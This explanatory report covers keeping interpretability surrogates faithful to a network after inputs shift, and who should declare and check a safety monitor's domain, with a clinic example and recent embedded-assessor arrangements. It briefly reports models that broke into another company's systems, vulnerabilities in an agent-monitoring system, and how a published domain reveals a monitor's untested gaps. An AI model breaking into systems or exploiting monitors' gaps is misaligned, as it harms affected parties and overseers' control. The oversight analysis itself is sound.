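Each transcoder feature has an activation strength and a direction, which is the pattern the feature adds to the layer's output when it is active. The transcoder learns these directions from its training inputs. Lim and colleagues argue that when the inputs change, for example to another language, the network starts using different directions while the transcoder keeps using the old ones.

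To measure the mismatch, they find the *r* directions along which the layer's output has the most energy, meaning the largest average squared value. Let Π_new be the projection onto these directions for the new inputs. A projection keeps the part of an output that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. Let Π_dec be the projection onto the transcoder's own *r* main directions. The faithfulness gap is

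Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Despite the name, the gap compares directions only. It doesn't test whether the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the network.

The first proposition limits how large the gap can become if the transcoder's main directions are those of the old inputs:

Δ ≤ (2/*γ*_old) × ‖*M*_new − *M*_old‖.

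*M* is a matrix that gives the energy in every direction, and *γ*_old is the difference in energy between the *r*th direction and the next one on the old inputs. A small change in the energy pattern can therefore produce only a small gap, unless those two directions have almost the same energy.

The second proposition connects the gap to a loss. The excess loss is the additional energy discarded by projecting onto the transcoder's directions instead of the best *r* directions for the new inputs. It satisfies

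(*γ*_new/2) × Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ [(*λ*_max − *λ*_min)/2] × Δ²,

where *λ*_max and *λ*_min are the highest and lowest energies on the new inputs.

A layer with two outputs and *r* = 1 shows how this works. On the old inputs, the energy is 4 along the horizontal direction and 1 along the vertical. The new inputs rotate this pattern by 30 degrees. The projections, written row by row, are

Π_dec = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Π_new = [0.75, 0.433; 0.433, 0.25].

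The entries differ by 0.25, 0.433, 0.433 and 0.25. Their squares add up to 0.5, so Δ² = 0.5 and Δ is about 0.71.

The total energy is 5. The best direction for the new inputs keeps 4 and loses 1. The old horizontal direction keeps 4 × cos² 30° + 1 × sin² 30° = 3.25 and loses 1.75, so the excess loss is 0.75. The second proposition gives the same result because, with only two directions, *γ*_new and *λ*_max − *λ*_min are both 3, and both limits are 3/2 × 0.5 = 0.75. The first proposition is looser here. *M* changes by 2.12, which gives a limit of 2/3 × 2.12 = 1.41, nearly twice the actual excess loss.

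The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer then corrects the transcoder in two steps:

1. **Rotate.** It turns the transcoder's main directions onto those that the network uses for the new inputs, choosing the rotation that changes the features' directions least. In the example, a feature that used to add (2, 0) to the output now adds (1.73, 1).
2. **Refit.** It adjusts each feature's direction so that the transcoder reproduces the new outputs more closely. Penalties discourage it from leaving the new main directions or moving far from the result of the first step.

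The features still activate on the same inputs and with the same strengths. Both steps have exact formulas, so the method needs no training, only about 2,000 recorded activations from the new inputs. It took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, a model about ten times as large. Retraining took about 39 minutes and 4 hours, respectively.

### How well the repair worked

Lim and colleagues tried the method on recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to make models hallucinate. One of their tests removes the 32 features that the transcoder ranks as most important for an answer and measures how far the model's score for that answer falls. A larger fall suggests that the transcoder has found features that matter. These are the results for GPT-2 small on the hallucination prompts:

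| Transcoder | Faithfulness gap | Effect of removing the top features |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The full method did best, but closing the gap completely gave the worst result. The second proposition is about lost energy, but a transcoder can have the right main directions and still assign them to the wrong features. Developers therefore can't use the gap by itself to decide whether a repair has succeeded.

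A second test replaced the layer's output with the transcoder's and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. The change fell from 0.0473 before the repair to 0.0014 after it. Retraining from scratch on the new prompts increased the change to 0.2763, which is surprising and may mean the prompts were too few or too similar to train on.

The gains were much smaller when the researchers repaired a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the study. The effect of removing the top features rose from 0.789 to 0.794, and the change in prediction loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

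### Why a repaired surrogate needs a new claim

The repair changes what the features do, even though their activations stay the same. In one example, GPT-2 small had to predict the word "American". The researchers measured how much three features favoured nationality words over unrelated ones. The total was −0.55 with the original directions and +1.39 after the repair. Someone reading the original transcoder would conclude that these features push the model away from nationality words, and the repair reverses that conclusion.

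The repaired transcoder is therefore a new surrogate, and the old test results don't apply to it. It may also match the network less well on the old inputs. In the two-dimensional example, if the old inputs return after the repair, the transcoder is 30 degrees off in the other direction and the excess loss is again 0.75. A builder who expects both old and new inputs has to test the repaired transcoder on both, or keep the two transcoders and rely on a monitor to choose between them.

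After the clinic's developers refit the rule list for children, the doctor has to read the new rules. The developers then have to test the new list on about 3,000 fresh messages about children, as they did for adults, and test it again on adults' messages, because a rule added for feverish babies might change the label on a message from a feverish adult. Until those tests are complete and someone with the authority has approved the wider domain, messages about children should still go to a nurse.

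## Who sets the domain and who may change it

The doctor can't approve the wider domain by herself, because she doesn't know how well the developers tested it. The developers can't either, because they don't know which symptoms are dangerous in a baby. At the clinic, these people can talk to each other. That may be harder elsewhere, where one company may train the network, another may build the surrogate and a third may use both.

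### The candidates

| Party | What it knows | Gain from a wide domain | Gain from a narrow domain | What it can observe after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's builder | How it fitted the surrogate and which inputs it tested | The surrogate looks more useful | Fewer tests and a better fidelity figure | Nothing, unless somebody sends it data |
| Network's developer | Training data, known weaknesses, planned updates | More customers | Less blame for uses outside the domain | Every input if it hosts the network, otherwise very little |
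| Organisation that deploys the network | Its users, their hazards and its own plans | Less work for its staff | Fewer accidents | Inputs, and often what happened afterwards |
| Independent assessor | Test methods and other companies' mistakes | A satisfied client | Less to answer for | Nothing once it leaves |
| Regulator | Accidents across the whole field | Fewer approvals to handle | Less blame for accidents | Reported incidents and what its inspectors find |

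The builder has the test results, but only the clinic hears from patients, so it might learn that someone whose message the network labelled routine ended up in hospital. The clinic also pays the nurses, however, and if a monitor sends them 3,300 hours of reading, its managers have a reason to want a wider domain to reduce that work.

A builder may want to declare a wide domain to help sell the surrogate, but may also want to leave out difficult messages, such as those about pregnancy, to meet a fidelity target.

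The network's developer may be able to spot problems that no single clinic can. If the network makes a certain mistake about once a year at each of 200 clinics, each clinic sees only one case, but a developer that collects their reports sees about 200 a year. An assessor has less at stake in how wide the domain is, although it may want its client to hire it again. A regulator can force the others to act but often learns of a problem only after an accident.

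### Two decisions

The use and its hazards determine the required domain, but the declared domain depends on the evidence. When the clinic starts admitting children, the required domain immediately expands to include them, while the declared domain stays the same until someone runs a test.

If one party makes both decisions, it can make them agree in writing without fixing the gap between them. For example, developers short of time might decide that the spring tests probably cover children too, or managers short of nurses might decide that children's messages contain no hazard worth listing.

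That is a reason to separate the decisions. The doctor and managers would set the required domain, because they know the patients and the dangers. The builder would set the declared domain, and the network's developer would tell everyone about new versions. Someone who set neither domain would then check that every input in the required domain is either in the declared domain or covered by another safeguard, such as a nurse.

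The checker has to compare the strength of the claims as well as the inputs they cover. As calculated earlier, a claim of at most 0.1% disagreement on average still allows disagreement on 20% of chest-pain messages. The doctor should therefore state a maximum disagreement rate for each dangerous group of messages, as well as listing the inputs.

Both sides also need the same definitions. If the doctor counts a 17-year-old as an adult and the developers' domain starts at 18, a checker who reads "adults" in both documents will miss the mismatch.

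Anyone should be able to add a hazard to the required domain or remove a group of messages from the declared domain immediately, since the worst result is extra work for the nurses. For example, a nurse who finds a disagreement about a new drug could exclude messages about that drug from the declared domain the same afternoon. Removing a hazard from the required domain or adding messages to the declared domain needs the checker's approval, because a mistake could leave a dangerous message without a safeguard.

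Separation also has a drawback. The doctor may ask for near-perfect agreement on everything because she doesn't pay for the tests, while the developers may declare a tiny domain that is easy to defend because they don't pay the nurses. Together, they could send almost every message to a nurse. The managers have to decide how much testing and nursing time to buy, but they shouldn't do this by rewriting either side's findings.

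### Cost, secrecy and uses that nobody can list

A small clinic can't easily afford an outside checker, but it and a neighbouring clinic could check each other's domains. A company that sells the same network and surrogate to 200 clinics could pay for one check of the declared domain. Each clinic would then only have to compare its own required domain with the declared one.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, accept that outside assessments take up AI companies' staff time and may delay other work. They suggest standard contracts and a staff member to coordinate the visit. They also point out that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have onsite inspections.

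Secrecy is a harder problem, because the clinic's checker may need to read patients' messages and an assessor at an AI company may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues propose supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and agreeing a cooling-off period afterwards.

Publishing a domain can also do harm, because an attacker can learn from a safety monitor's declared domain where the monitor hasn't been tested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for withholding some safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A company can show the full domain to the checker and a shorter version to the public, but the public then has to trust the checker.

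The most serious difficulty is setting a domain for a general-purpose model. The clinic's network does one job, but people use a chatbot to draft contracts, ask about medicines and write code, without saying so in advance. A company that builds a product on such a model can at least describe that product. The operator of an open chatbot can define required domains by hazard instead of by use, though only for hazards that somebody has thought of. For example, one required domain could be "any conversation in which somebody asks for the dose of a drug", whatever their reason for asking.

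### Assessing one use at a time

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody should try to assess a general model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, with an operational design domain for AI as its framework.

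The framework has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics, and assets such as data and money. Assessors work through every category, even those that seem harmless. The protected characteristics include age, language, and pregnancy and maternity, the ones that caused unexpected problems for the clinic.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data don't adequately represent some groups. If somebody uses it on darker skin, it may miss a cancer. The clinic could fill in the same form:

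| Field | Clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The spring messages contain almost nothing about children |
| Trigger | A parent writes about a two-year-old |
| Application | Human health |
| Protected characteristic | Age |
| Possible effect | The network labels an urgent message routine |

The assessors then rate how severe and how likely the harm is, choose a safeguard and rate the harm again. The clinic would most want an estimate of the likelihood, but Khlaaf leaves open how to make one for an AI system.

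The proposal fits organisations that use a model they didn't build, since they can describe their own application. It dates from March 2023 and gives GPT-3 as an example of a general model. Companies now give models long tasks as agents, and one task may involve searching medical records, writing code and sending emails. Assessors applying the proposal would have to decide whether such a task counts as one use or three.

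### Deriving the conditions from data

Khlaaf's form only works if the people filling it in know what to write. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead derive the domain from recorded situations. They argue that experts can often state the range of one condition but struggle to write down how conditions interact, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather.

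Each recorded situation inside the domain becomes an anchor. A new situation *x* gets a score for its closeness to each anchor:

*α*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−*d*ᵢ²/2),

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from anchor *i*, measured in units of that anchor's width. The method then combines the scores:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × …

The situation is inside the domain if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold. Suppose the clinic uses only the patient's age and has two anchors, at 30 and 40, each with a width of 10 years:

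| Patient's age | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 35 | 0.99 |
| 18 | 0.53 |
| 17 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the boundary happens to fall between 17 and 18.

The method can also use situations known to be outside the domain. Suppose the developers record a 16-year-old as outside and allow such cases a score of at most 0.3. The 16-year-old currently scores 0.41, so the method narrows the anchor that contributes most, the one at age 30. Reducing its width to about 7 years lowers the score to 0.19. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the boundary moves to between 20 and 21, so this one record also excludes patients aged 18 to 20.

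The calculation is automatic, but people choose the inputs that determine its result. They decide which records count as inside or outside the domain, and they set a false-exclusion budget, the share of valid situations that the domain may wrongly reject. The method calculates the threshold from this budget. Christensen and colleagues require people to document these inputs, which helps a checker because the same records and settings always produce the same boundary, regardless of the records' order.

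Recorded data can't replace the doctor's list, because in August the clinic has no messages about the child patients everyone knows are coming. The method is better suited to the declared domain, which should follow the evidence. Even there, the anchors would have to be messages on which the developers had compared the rule list with the network, since a record that a message arrived doesn't show that the two agree on it. The method also takes numbers as input, such as speed and altitude, and most of what matters in a patient's message isn't a number.

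### Chemical models and the EU AI Act

Chemical regulation already divides the work much as described above. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. One is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. A model fitted to simple alcohols, for example, has no basis for predictions about metal compounds. Another is that a model should have a mechanistic interpretation, but only "if possible".

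Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that wants to use a model's prediction instead of a laboratory test must show that its substance falls within the domain declared by the model's developer. The European Chemicals Agency can check this. The arrangement is easier to run than the clinic's would be, because a substance's structure does not change from day to day.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider states an AI system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions. For high-risk systems, the provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so stating a narrow purpose isn't enough to protect it. For example, if many clinics use a product meant for adults on children, the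 provider should have considered that use.

Under the Act, a user takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, which may cover the clinic's network. If the clinic trained the network for its own use, it is already the provider. If it bought a network intended for adults and used it on children's messages, it might become the provider, though lawyers could argue about whether a new group of patients counts as a modification.

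For most uses on that list, the provider checks its own compliance, so the Act doesn't guarantee an outside check. The duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Assessors inside AI companies

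Outside assessors gained much more access to frontier developers in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems, but they couldn't query the model involved.

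In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at the company, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It had kept the right to veto publication of METR's review of its August risk report.

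In September, before choosing its assessors, OpenAI published its own priorities for them as four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the four organisations published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

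| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and training data; OpenAI must confirm what staff say in conversation, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
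| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no published results on internal-only models |

None of these assessors has announced a check of a surrogate's domain. But their findings also have domains, and OpenAI has a lot of influence over them. If METR finds nothing wrong in the largest training run, it has learned little about the smaller ones. Transluce's public report can't cover the models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version.

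OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. However, Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This will show readers where the assessment stopped, which is much of the purpose of declaring a domain.

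Charnock and colleagues recommend giving assessors more control. Under their proposal, a company would grant every request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse and shared that reason. Serious incidents and material changes would trigger a targeted investigation. For a surrogate, a new version of the network or a new group of users should count as a material change.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This resembles a builder declaring a domain and an outsider testing it. A developer might make only claims that are easy to defend, and assessors would need another party's list of hazards to notice a missing claim.

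How to pay evaluators is also unsettled. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it, and that Anthropic remains responsible for its models' safety.

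### When the clinic admits children

The manager who agreed to admit children has to act first, because she knows the date before anyone else. Work then passes between several people:

1. The manager tells the doctor and the developers before September.
2. The doctor adds children to the required domain. She lists the main dangers, such as a feverish newborn or a baby who won't feed, and the disagreement rate she will accept for each.
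3. The developers send every message about a child to a nurse.
4. The developers collect children's messages, then refit and retest the rule list as described earlier.
5. A colleague who worked on neither domain compares the new declared domain with the doctor's requirements.
6. The managers approve the wider domain or keep the nurses on the job.

If the clinic receives 10,000 messages in three months and a tenth are about children, step 4 would take nine months to collect the 3,000 messages for the test, plus time to refit the list. At two minutes each, the nurses would need 100 hours to read them. After one month the developers would have about 330 messages. If they found no disagreements in those, they could support a claim that the disagreement rate is below roughly 1%. The managers may want to switch over then, but the doctor should decide whether 1% is acceptable, because that depends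 on the danger to the children. For a rare danger, such as a feverish newborn, even 3,000 messages may contain too few cases, and those messages should stay with a nurse.

When the domain does change, the clinic should add an entry to a permanent record:

| Entry | Old claim | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Rule list | Version 5 | Version 6 |
| Required domain | Messages about adults | Messages about adults and children |
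| Declared domain | Adults, in English, under 300 words | Adults and children, in English, under 300 words, except feverish newborns |
| Evidence | 3,000 messages about adults | 3,000 fresh messages about each group |
| Everything else | Nurse | Nurse |
| Reason for the change | First release | The clinic admits children |
| Proposed, checked and approved by | Three names and dates | Three names and dates |

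If the developers retrain the network next spring, anyone can see from the version numbers that the tests used the old network. The old entries have to stay so that a nurse who finds a mislabelled message from October can look up which claim applied that day and whether it covered the message.

The record should also include rule lists that failed. A list whose true disagreement rate is just over the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developers test three such lists on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%, and a checker who saw only the successful test could not tell that the developers had tried other lists.
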